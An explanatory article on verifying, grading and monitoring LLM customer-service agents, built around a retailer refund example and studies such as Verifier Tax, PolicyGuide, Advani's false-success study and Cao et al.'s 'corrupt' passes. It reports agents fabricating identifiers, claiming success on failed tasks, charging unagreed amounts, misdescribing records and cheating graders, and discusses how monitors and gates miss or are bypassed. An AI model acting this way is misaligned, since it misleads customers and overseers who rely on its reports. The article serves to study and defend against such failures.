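The verifier reportedly intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations. After an intervention, agents completed the task in anywhere from almost none to 21% of cases. The architectures with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for). Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the "verifier tax".

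In one retail run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the run counted as a success. GPT-OSS-20B made up or misused identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs.

The verifier did sometimes work as intended. An airline customer claimed to have booked ten hours earlier and demanded a full refund, but the booking record showed that more than 24 hours had passed. The verifier rejected the refund, and the agent explained the policy, refused again when the customer insisted and handed the case to a person.

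Sah and colleagues describe the 94% figure inconsistently. In the abstract it is a share of non-compliant actions, while in the introduction and conclusion it is a share of episodes, meaning whole runs. Their results section defines it as the probability that the verifier intercepts a non-compliant proposal, and gives 94.1% for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. It can't be a share of runs, because only 27% to 71% of runs had any intervention, depending on the combination, and about half did for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. So the figure is per proposal, but no table gives the numbers behind it.

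The 94% figure also can't refer to the same violations as the safe success rate, unless the audit counted proposals that the verifier had already blocked. At least 620 of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs with a verifier contained an identifier violation. If those violations got past a verifier that caught 94% of violations, it must have rejected nearly 10,000 others. But the whole study recorded only about 2,400 sequences of rejections, and nearly all of them contained a single rejection.

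The verifier's instructions are a likely explanation. They required it to approve any tool that searches for a customer's ID, because agents need such tools to verify identity. A lookup of "John Doe" is such a search, so the verifier had to approve it. Sah and colleagues propose a better gate that would reject any identifier that hadn't appeared in an earlier tool result, but they didn't test it.

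The results without a verifier matter most for the idea of a tax, because safe success was already between 0.0% and 2.6%, and adding a verifier left it unchanged or raised it slightly. The two models tested were weak and almost never completed a task by the rules. The study doesn't show that "Enforcement reduces SSR", which is how Dantas and colleagues list the finding in their review.

The recovery figures are shaky too. They count any completed task, including those that broke a rule, and interventions include technical errors as well as the verifier's rejections. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B in retail covers only safety rejections, of which there were three. A broader count for the same model and tasks gives about 17%. These agents usually failed whether or not the verifier blocked them. Across all runs with a verifier, the success rate was 18.7% for runs with rejections but no technical errors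 and 21.3% for runs with neither.

Accepting the last proposal after three rejections had little effect on the results. It happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier, and counting those runs as failures would have removed one success. The token figures include both the planner and the verifier, and no architecture had a planner alone. Adding only a verifier would presumably multiply token use by less than 2.0 to 2.8.

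Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence "Very Low", their lowest grade, because it comes from one study on one benchmark. They found no replication, and there is some reason to doubt that one would produce similar numbers. In a separate experiment by Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2% of retail tasks within 15 turns, compared with about 21% in the main experiment under the same limit. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two results because the simulated customer behaves randomly, but the difference seems too large for randomness to explain.

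Dantas and colleagues suggest how blocking actions could make an agent worse. Models may have seen few refusals in training, so a refusal puts them in an unfamiliar situation where they make more mistakes, and each mistake makes the situation even less familiar. Over T steps with an error rate of ε per step, mistakes could then grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. They present this as a hypothesis, and there is little support for it in the logs from Sah and colleagues, where over 95% of rejections weren't followed by another in the same turn.

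Other results also suggest that checking actions does not, in general, reduce task completion. FORGE's rules raised the share of airline tasks that recent models completed, and *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few small checks in code could do the same on its benchmark. The actions those checks blocked would have corrupted a record and made the task impossible to finish.

### Giving the agent a permitted next step

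If agents recover badly from a refusal, one remedy is to tell them what to do before they get one. The system in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) does this. A language model first turns the policy into a flowchart. For the retailer, the steps might be, in order, identifying the customer, checking the delivery date, getting approval, getting confirmation and paying. Each step has a condition that the conversation or the tool results must meet.

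Whenever the customer writes, a judge model starts from the saved position in the flowchart, moves to the first step whose condition isn't met, and sends the agent that step's requirements. The judge accepts the customer's word for choices and consent, but facts must be confirmed by a tool result. Ordinary code stores the position, so tracking it doesn't depend on the model's memory. Before trying to pay, the retailer's agent would be instructed to state the amount and ask the customer to approve it, if the confirmation step were suitably worded.

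Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-Bench with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, giving the agent four attempts at each task. Their main measure is Pass⁴, the share of tasks that the agent completes on all four attempts. They compared PolicyGuide with an unguided agent and with their own earlier system, which checks only calls that change a record and explains each refusal.

| Tasks | Unguided | Check on changes only | PolicyGuide |
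|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement comes from telecom, where the agent has to diagnose faults in a fixed order, often without changing any records, so the earlier system has little to check. The retail gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

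To see whether agents also followed the procedure, two members of the team separately wrote out the required order of steps for the telecom tasks, then reconciled their versions. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs completed the task and followed every step, compared with 17.5% for the unguided agent and 13.1% for the check on changes alone. This measure resembles safe success, and 56.2% is far above any safe success rate in the Verifier Tax study, although the models, tasks and rules all differ.

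The flowchart alone wasn't enough, because agents needed something external to keep track of their place in it. Putting the flowchart in the agent's own instructions and removing the judge lowered Pass⁴ on a smaller set of retail tasks from 0.575 to 0.350.

PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than at blocking it. It stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call gets through. It also allows the call if the judge model returns an error. On airline tasks where the right response is to refuse, the simpler check succeeded on all four attempts at every task, while PolicyGuide did so on 91.7% of tasks. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is reasonable for a $240 refund but not for a question about opening hours. A company could use PolicyGuide to steer the agent and add a strict check after it to block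 unauthorised payments.

JevAct provides some independent support because it also returns specific feedback, including any troubleshooting steps the agent has skipped. In *Think Before You Act*, all eight models tested on telecom tasks improved, and the share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, a stronger model, gained less, rising from 74.6% to 82.5%. On airline tasks, four models improved on this measure and two got worse. *Soteria* (2026) proposes a related design that gives a blocked agent the next steps of a plan that software has already verified.

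*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies agent actions that go wrong without producing an error message. For example, if a file gains a line at the top after an agent reads it, the agent might replace lines 40 to 52, overwrite the wrong code and report success. In tests on 640 edits, edits by line number corrupted the file 99.1% of the time after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the code they were meant to replace failed without corrupting the file when the quotation didn't match exactly, so the agent could read the file again and retry. A version that refused whenever it was unsure made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

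Althoubi also built a checker for typed commands. It tests whether a command is well formed and whether the program and options it names exist. On 9,930 commands it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones, with a median time of 2.55 milliseconds. It also rejected 10.0% of valid commands, or 7.0% once it stopped judging the most ambiguous kind of option.

Wrongly rejecting even 7.0% of valid commands would be a lot in practice. Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, but a competent agent makes far fewer mistakes. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 48 and wrongly reject nearly 70 valid ones. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands based only on the first two tests, which caught half of all errors and never rejected a valid command. For doubtful options, the agent would get a warning instead.

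The checker doesn't test whether a command is a good idea, so a valid command to delete the customer database would pass. Althoubi measured only whether the checker caught errors, and nobody has yet shown how many more tasks agents finish because of it.

### Actions that never reach the gate

Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect gate keeps an agent within a procedure only if it checks every action that could be the agent's first departure from it. A gate that checks only payments therefore can't enforce the retailer's identity rule, because refusing a payment doesn't undo an earlier disclosure.

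The same applies to actions that bypass the gate for technical reasons. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compared controls at different positions in an agent's system. Controls near the tools can inspect a tool call's contents but detect fewer kinds of action. Controls in the operating system can in principle detect nearly all kinds, but only as low-level events such as opening a file, with no indication of which task or tool call they belong to. The tests supported this pattern but covered only 4 of 15 action types, and the operating-system control tested detected less than its position would allow. The study also counted an action as checked if it passed through a control, whether or not the control made the right decision.

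They recommend combining controls at different layers. For its refunds, the retailer could more simply give the payment system's password to the gate instead of the agent. Any payment that bypasses the gate then fails, even if nobody anticipated that route.

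## Judging whether a finished task was done properly

Once the gate has let a refund through and the conversation is over, the retailer still has to find out whether the agent did the job properly. Engineers call any procedure that decides this a grader. It can be a few lines of code, a judge model or a person. The evidence comes in four kinds: the agent's own report, the final state of the company's systems, the trace, and a judge model's verdict. Relying on any one of them would pass some refunds that should fail:

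| Evidence | A refund it would wrongly pass |
|---|---|
| The agent's own report | The agent tells the customer that $240 is on its way, but the payment call returned an error and the agent never tried again. |
| The final state of the systems | The ledger shows one refund of $240 to the right account, but the agent opened a stranger's order while looking for the customer's. |
| The trace | Every step is there in the right order and the payment system returned "accepted", but the bank sent the money back two days later because the customer had closed the account. |
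| A judge model's verdict | The carrier's record shows delivery 45 days ago. The customer claimed 20 days, the agent repeated that figure with confidence, and the judge accepted it. |

Checking the ledger would catch the missing payment in the first row, and checking it again a week later would catch the returned one. Code can search the trace for orders that belong to someone else and compare the carrier's date with today's. Most of these checks are easy to run, but the retailer has to know that it needs them.

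### When the agent reports success

The agent's report is the easiest evidence to get, and often the only evidence the customer sees. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often such reports are wrong, using 9,876 published runs on τ²-Bench by models from eight families. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of these runs. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for claims of success, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for admissions such as "I cannot".

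In 616 failed runs, the agent claimed success without admitting any problem. These runs made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks, about 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. About one in ten of all airline and retail runs, including the successful ones, ended this way.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview did so in 79%. Qwen's model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these runs the reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

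Advani's labels may be slightly too broad. An agent that cancels a booking against the airline's policy and truthfully reports it also fails the task and uses the same phrases. Some of the 616 reports may therefore have been accurate about what the agent did and wrong only in implying that it was allowed. A retailer that counts its agent's reports would record both kinds of report as completed tasks, so the distinction matters more for understanding the models than for running a business.

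The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also operate and check the phone, and it's hard to convince someone that a phone works when it still has no signal. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because it rests on 15 false reports in a single domain. The retailer could easily act on it anyway by having the payment system send the customer a receipt instead of leaving the agent to announce the refund.

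A second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated email, payment and shopping apps. These runs avoid the problem of interpreting phrases because the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. The agent recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which it recorded a verdict. The percentage itself is unlikely to carry over to a current agent, because the models, such as GPT-4o, are old and Advani left out agent designs that always recorded success.

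### What a correct final state can hide

τ-bench and τ²-Bench rely mainly on the database, not the agent's word, and compare its final state with the one the task should produce. This suits agents well, because there are often many acceptable routes to the same result and nobody has to list them. The agent also can't improve its score by sounding confident.

But the final state can't show whether the agent broke a rule about how to reach it, as with the retailer's missing confirmation. The problem is worst in tasks the agent should refuse, because the expected final state is then the same as the starting state. An agent can mislead the customer throughout and still pass if it changes nothing.

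Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run "corrupt" if it passes the benchmark but the agent did something improper on the way. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as the judge. It received the policy, the expected actions and the whole transcript, and six of its verdicts on each run counted towards the result:

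- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy (I_pc)
- whether it described the policy correctly (I_pf)
- whether it did what it claimed to have done (I_ec)
- whether it reported data from its tools correctly (I_df)
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes (I_intent)
- whether it answered the customer's questions (I_qf)

Each verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With U as 1 for a run that passed τ-bench and 0 for one that failed, the stricter score is

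U′ = U · I_pc · I_pf · I_ec · I_df · I_intent · I_qf

Like the safe success rate, this measure gives no credit for a run with a violation, but it also covers what the agent tells the customer.

| Model and tasks | Passed τ-bench | Also passed all six checks | Passes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
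| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A company choosing between the two weaker models for retail work would pick Mistral's on the ordinary score and Kimi on the stricter one.

Some of the corrupt successes would have cost a real company money. A simulated airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but handed the case to a human with a summary describing her as Gold. The database hadn't changed, so the run passed. In another run, Mistral's model charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69. Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m., and when the chosen payment method failed, it switched to a gift card without asking.

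The headline range of 27% to 78% can mislead, because most of these runs did not involve a forbidden action. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and counted 50 in which the agent had broken a rule through its actions or decisions, including some needless transfers to a human. That works out to roughly 11% of GPT-5's airline passes, 15% of Kimi's and 29% of Mistral's. The other runs had problems such as a misquoted price, an invented cancellation rule or an unanswered question.

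Telling a customer the wrong refund amount is still serious. But the score gives an unanswered question the same weight as an unauthorised charge, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The retailer should instead report the six results separately and decide which failures should stop a release. It might refuse to release an agent that ever pays without confirmation, but tolerate one that occasionally fails to answer a question about opening hours.

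### How far to trust a judge model

The corrupt-success figures depend on GPT-5's judgement. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 violations it reported and agreed with 134 (89%), including 124 of the 131 airline cases. In one false alarm, GPT-5 mistook an agent's explicit refusal for an approval.

Both checks started from violations that the judge had reported, so they show that it rarely raised a false alarm, but not how many violations it missed. Missed violations matter more than usual here because the judge, GPT-5, graded its own runs alongside its competitors' and came out best. The false-alarm rate was nearly the same for all three models, so the judge doesn't seem to have flagged the other two unfairly. It could still have missed more violations in its own runs, and finding out would require people to read a sample of the runs in which it reported no violations.

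Advani instead tested whether judges could tell a false report of success from a true one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded about 95 runs with false reports and 105 that had succeeded. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

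The judges had access to the agent's tool calls but did little better than chance, and none scored above 0.64. Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.64 only after Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript; with the message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, and telling it to work through a checklist made no difference.

Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Advani compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure, and the judges consistently rated the admitted failures as more likely to have failed. Both groups had failed, so a judge that looked only at the outcome would have rated them alike.

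The same reasoning undermines Advani's AppWorld result, which the paper presents as further evidence that judges fail. The best judge scored 0.54, but every run in that comparison had failed. A perfect judge, asked whether the agent had completed the task, would therefore have answered no each time and scored 0.5.

Advani recommends a much simpler tool for finding false successes, a classifier that counts words and short phrases. It scored 0.83 on tasks not seen in training and took about a millisecond per run. The paper also reports that if each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier's figures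 imply that about 7% of the runs in its test were false successes. The AUROC scores don't depend on this proportion, and they still favour the classifier, though by a smaller margin than "72% against 13%" suggests.

Agreement with people also depends on the question. In a separate check, Advani had GPT-5 sort 200 failed runs into false claims and honest failures. GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 83.5% of the runs, while the simple phrase search agreed on 91.5%.

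Cao and colleagues found that most violations reported by a well-informed judge model were real. Advani measured something different, and found that judge models did poorly at ranking true and false reports of success. Neither result gives the retailer a reason to ask a judge model whether the $240 arrived when it can check the ledger. No database records whether the agent misdescribed the refund policy, so either a judge model or a person has to check that.

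### When the grader is wrong

When a task is judged by comparing databases, somebody still has to decide what the right final state is. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. Cao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered to book her a new flight. The software playing the customer accepted the offer and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The run passed with the database unchanged.

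If the conversation had continued and the agent had made the booking, the agent would have failed the task. The people who wrote the task expected the customer either to accept the refusal or to talk the agent into a forbidden change. They hadn't thought of a new booking, which the policy allows. A new booking would also have met the task's two written requirements, that the agent not cancel the old reservation or change its flight, so one part of the grader would have passed the agent and the other would have failed it.

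Benchmarks for coding agents have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro give agents software problems and grade each proposed fix by running tests on it. In 2026, OpenAI audited both benchmarks and found flawed tests in each. A flawed test can accept a fix that doesn't work. It can also reject one that does, so a low score may result from flawed tests.

Cheating is harder to score, since the final result may look right. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 for the same model behaviour, depending on how METR scored cheating. A company that quotes such an estimate should therefore also state how the grader scored cheating.

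An error is hardest to find when the work and the check share it. *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, by Pandey at Salesforce, describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which a coding agent misreads an ambiguous requirement early in its work. The agent bases everything that follows on the misreading, including the tests. The tests pass, the reviewer finds no major problem in the code, and the company releases a feature that nobody asked for. The tests miss the error because they compare the code with the agent's interpretation of the requirement, and that interpretation is what needs checking.

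VeriGuard has the same weakness, since one model writes both the program and the conditions it must meet. The retailer would face it again if a language model wrote its test conversations and, like the agent, treated "I want my $240 back" as a confirmation. The agent would pass those tests every time. A judge model that read the rule the same way would also miss the mistake, and its approval would make the retailer more confident that the agent was right.

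Pandey's remedy is to have the agent state its interpretation of the task before any code exists. The agent first writes a specification with its assumptions, its unanswered questions and a definition of success. It then separates the questions it can look up, such as whether the company already has suitable code, from those that need a person's decision. It must cite evidence for the answers it looks up. Each success criterion then becomes a test, and a table links every criterion to the code and test that satisfy it. Several agents review the result before they see one another's findings, and a final judge can overturn a pass but not a failure.

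Pandey reports using this process on a small feature for an app designer that lets users disconnect a text property from a data field. The agents settled most questions from the existing code. They asked a person only whether disconnecting the field should clear the whole text or keep the part the user had typed. The team chose to clear it all, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the agents changed the tests before continuing.

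This example supports asking early, since a test based on the old assumption would have passed. It is weaker evidence for the whole process, because Salesforce describes only two pieces of work and doesn't compare them with work done another way. If the separate reviewers all use the same model and start from the same sentence, they may also misread it in the same way. A person who knows what the retailer wants is a better check on the specification than a fifth reviewing agent.

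### What a pass before release predicts

If the retailer runs its agent only once on each test refund before customers use it, it will learn little about how the agent will handle next month's refunds, even if its graders are good.

The Pass⁴ scores for PolicyGuide were one case of a general measure, pass^k, which covers any number of attempts k. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

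pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a chance of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass@k instead measures the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k and makes an unreliable agent look better the more often it tries. Pass@k may be a reasonable measure for a software team that can discard bad attempts, but not for a retailer that uses an agent to issue refunds, because the retailer can't discard the bad ones.

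Nobody knows p exactly, so testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average the result over all tasks. Suppose the agent handles a test refund correctly in seven of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of those runs, and 35 of them avoid the bad one, so pass^4 is 50%.

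It is important to average over tasks last because some tasks are harder than others. GPT-5 passed 79% of its retail runs in the corrupt-success study. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all four attempts on about 39% of tasks, since 0.79⁴ is 0.39. The actual figure was 58%, because the failures were concentrated in certain tasks and the agent did better than the formula predicts on the rest. The agent may repeatedly fail customers with an awkward kind of refund while the average looks respectable, so the retailer should report results by type of case.

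When Cao and colleagues also required all six checks to pass, GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24%. Under the same requirement, the other two models scored between 2% and 6% across retail and airline tasks. Their errors often differed from one attempt to the next, so a single clean transcript is poor evidence that an agent follows procedure.

A perfect record can also mislead if it is short. An agent that wrongly pays 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 independent tests without an error. If the retailer wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 such tests in a row with no errors. That is practical for an agent that answers in seconds, if grading doesn't require a person to read each run.

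Statistics of this kind depend on the tests resembling real work, and simulated customers are only partly realistic. Another language model usually plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. This lets a company run thousands of test conversations without involving real customers. But the simulator can make mistakes, as it did when it ended the conversation before the new flight could be booked, and it's unlikely to reproduce behavior that its instructions leave out. Real customers send a photograph of the wrong parcel, come back the next day with only some of the details, or reply to a message that the agent sent to a relative.

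Conditions change on the company's side too. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* recommends varying the tests by rewording the customer's request, renaming data fields, changing the order in which tools return information, and making some tools fail. The retailer might rename the carrier's "delivered" field in one test and make the carrier's system time out in another. If the agent then takes the delivery date from the customer's message, it has a weakness that the original tests would not have revealed.

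The tracker also recommends repeating the tests at regular intervals to catch any unnoticed decline. A model update is an obvious time to repeat them, since the earlier results apply to the old model. The graders may also need rechecking then. When Advani trained a classifier on runs by 2024 models and tested it on runs by newer models, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the version trained on newer runs and tested on unfamiliar tasks. The newer models made the same kind of false claim in different words.

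Companies' experience suggests that passing internal tests is a weak guarantee that an agent will work properly. In June 2026, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* surveyed 157 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Half said that in the past year their organisation had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. A quarter said this had happened more than once. Another 36% reported no such failure, 8% did no testing before release, and 6% didn't track causes closely enough to know. Without those last two groups, the share reporting a failure is about 58%.

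These numbers don't give the chance that a tested agent will fail. A company that released 50 agents and had trouble with one counts the same as a company whose only agent went wrong, and the failures could be anything from a wrong answer to a broken process. The respondents also chose to take part, so people with bad experiences may be overrepresented.

Only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results didn't match what happened in practice, followed by bias or inconsistency at 21%. Even so, about a third said they already let low-risk agents release changes based on automated tests alone, and another third were preparing to allow it within a year. Fewer than a quarter checked in real time whether their live agents' answers were right.

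A follow-up in July found more trust in automated evaluation but no fewer failures. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of VentureBeat's results, reports that 13% of 108 respondents now trusted automated evaluation. The share reporting a failure after a passed test was almost unchanged at 49%, while complaints about tests not matching practice fell from 29% to 19%. Trust rose from about 8 people in June to 14 in July, and a change in who answered could account for the difference.

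VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes the increase mainly to companies that had not yet had such a failure. Those that had were much less trusting, yet they were moving faster towards releasing agents without human review. This may be because companies that use agents heavily have more chances to see one fail and more reason to automate their release, a simpler explanation than VentureBeat's, which treats the failures as a cause. The trusting companies may have better tests, but they may also have released fewer agents or looked less closely at the results.

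## Monitoring agents in daily use

Even if its agent did well in testing, the retailer needs records of what the agent does to know how it is treating customers this week. The retailer also needs some way of choosing which records to read.

### What a trace has to record

An ordinary application log omits most of what someone monitoring an agent needs to know. In an example from *AI Agent Observability*, a guide by the monitoring vendor Sentry, the log shows only that a chat request succeeded after 4.2 seconds. In that time, the agent called its model five times. On the third call, the model picked the wrong tool, which returned outdated information that the model then summarised accurately. The log contains no error because no component crashed.

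For the $240 refund, a useful trace would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | In the $240 refund | What the retailer can't work out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The logged-in customer's ID | Whether the order belonged to that customer |
| Agent and version | Versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules | Whether a fault began with last week's update |
| Permissions | May read orders, may request payments | Whether the agent misused its access or simply had too much |
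| Each call and its result | Carrier lookup: delivered 20 days ago | Where the delivery date came from |
| Each rule decision | Payment held, then released after a supervisor approved $240 | Whether the gate ran, and which rule decided |

The trace should also keep the text that the harness passed to the model at each step. Otherwise a reader can see that the agent wrote "20 days" but not whether it had the carrier's record or only the customer's claim. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 184 failures in an older dataset that kept only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the cause.

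The harness and the gate should write these entries, because an agent that can fill in its own "confirmed" field can also make its work look better than it was. Chen and colleagues collected their traces without changing the agent, using software that copies everything passing between the agent and the model.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common names for the records software produces, is working on conventions for agents. The basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Spans nest, so the span for a customer's request contains one for the agent, which contains one for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the agent's ID, name and version where they are available. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that produced the response. Recording messages is "Opt-In", so a company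 that keeps the defaults gets timings and token counts but not the conversation. The fields for creating an agent don't cover its permissions, and the retailer would probably have to define its own fields for those and for the gate's decisions.

The conventions have "Development" status, so they can still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the project has moved them to their own repository and no longer maintains the old page. Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release in the new repository by 21 August.

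The standard names for AI monitoring fields are not yet final, and changes to them can break alarms. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI fields in five consecutive versions, one of which replaced the field naming the model's provider. An alarm that searches for the old name finds no matching runs, so it stays silent, just as it would if nothing were wrong. Honeycomb, another vendor, documents how to translate a company's existing names into the standard ones before the data arrives. The retailer can also plant a known fault after each update to check whether the alarm still goes off.

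### Running, right and in scope

Companies use "monitoring" to mean three different things, and a product that does one may not do the others. Whiting (2026), in *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)*, points out that the established tools warn of slow applications, failing servers and busy networks. They can show the retailer whether its agent is running, but not whether it refunds the right amounts or stays within its job.

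| Question | A measure for the refund agent | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it running? | Share of customer messages answered within 10 seconds | Code, on every run |
| Is its work right? | Share of refunds where the policy allowed the payment and the right amount reached the right account | Code for the ledger and dates, people or a judge model for the rest, on a sample |
| Is it in scope? | Number of orders opened that belong to anyone but the verified customer | Code, on every run |

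An agent can answer in two seconds and pay every refund correctly while also looking through the orders of unrelated customers. An agent that is offline never exceeds its scope, but it does no work either. Whether an agent stays within its scope is the hardest question to answer and, judging by VentureBeat's survey, the one that most companies don't check in real time.

A few slow replies are normal, so the retailer can watch their rate. But showing a customer a stranger's order is a disclosure, so a single case should raise an alarm.

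### How many runs to read

The calculation behind the 300 error-free tests before release also applies to live runs. If 1% of live runs fail, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one failure. Reading the sample takes a reviewer 30 hours at six minutes a run.

Finding a failure gives the reviewer only a rough idea of how often failures happen. If the reviewer finds three in 300 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. Rare failures are also harder to find. If one run in 1,000 fails, reading 300 runs gives only a 26% chance of seeing a failure, and the retailer would have to read about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%.

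Knowing which kinds of runs are likely to fail saves most of this work. Suppose refunds for faulty goods make up 5% of runs, and the agent gets a fifth of them wrong but makes no mistakes elsewhere. The overall failure rate is still 1%, but reading 14 of the faulty-goods runs gives a 96% chance of finding a failure. This depends on the retailer guessing the right category, so it should keep reading some runs at random to catch problems it didn't anticipate.

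### How many alarms to expect

An automatic monitor can go through every run and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a week, 1% of them faulty, and the monitor flags 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, or about 15%. Sound runs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound runs produces many more false alarms than real ones.

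At six minutes an alarm, the retailer needs 58.5 hours of review a week, or about one and a half full-time reviewers. Because about 15% of alarms are real faults, a reviewer finds one fault in every 6.5 runs read, compared with one in 100 when reading at random. But these estimates assume that the monitor catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags only 5% of sound runs, which is far better than the judge models in Advani's tests could achieve.

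Most monitors give each run a score, and the company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. If a stricter threshold catches 70% of faulty runs and flags 1% of sound ones, the retailer gets 169 alarms, of which 70 are real, and spends 17 hours reading the flagged runs. The looser threshold catches 20 more faults but raises 416 more alarms, which adds about two hours of reading per extra fault. The looser threshold is worthwhile if a missed fault costs the retailer more than those two hours of staff time. Payments and apologies therefore deserve different thresholds, because sending $240 to the wrong person costs more than that and a clumsy apology costs less.

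The share of alarms that are false also rises as the agent improves. If only 0.1% of runs are faulty, the original monitor raises about 509 alarms a week, of which nine are real. Reviewers who see 56 false alarms for each real one will start closing them unread, and the monitor will stop working as a control.

Hiring more readers is expensive. The retailer can do more by replacing scores with exact checks where it has the facts, since a search for payments without a button press raises hardly any false alarms. It can also group alarms by cause, because 200 alarms from one outage at the carrier are one problem. It can probably remove any alarm that has never led anyone to change anything.

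### Finding the step that went wrong

An alarm tells the retailer which run to open. Somebody then has to find the step that caused the trouble, a task that researchers call failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the rest of the run adjust, and call the result τₜ. Step t is decisive if

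Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling it, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, but the best score for identifying the decisive step was 14.2%. On one hand-built system with long runs, no method found that step more than 8.77% of the time.

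Newer models do much better, though even on easier cases the best are still wrong about half the time. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 126 of the Who&When failures. GPT-5.5 found the step in 45.2% of them, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated runs. Random guessing got 11.9%. The 126 cases exclude the hand-built system's runs, which are harder, so the improvement over 14.2% is smaller than it looks. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that many of a small model's guesses on those runs missed by more than 30 steps.

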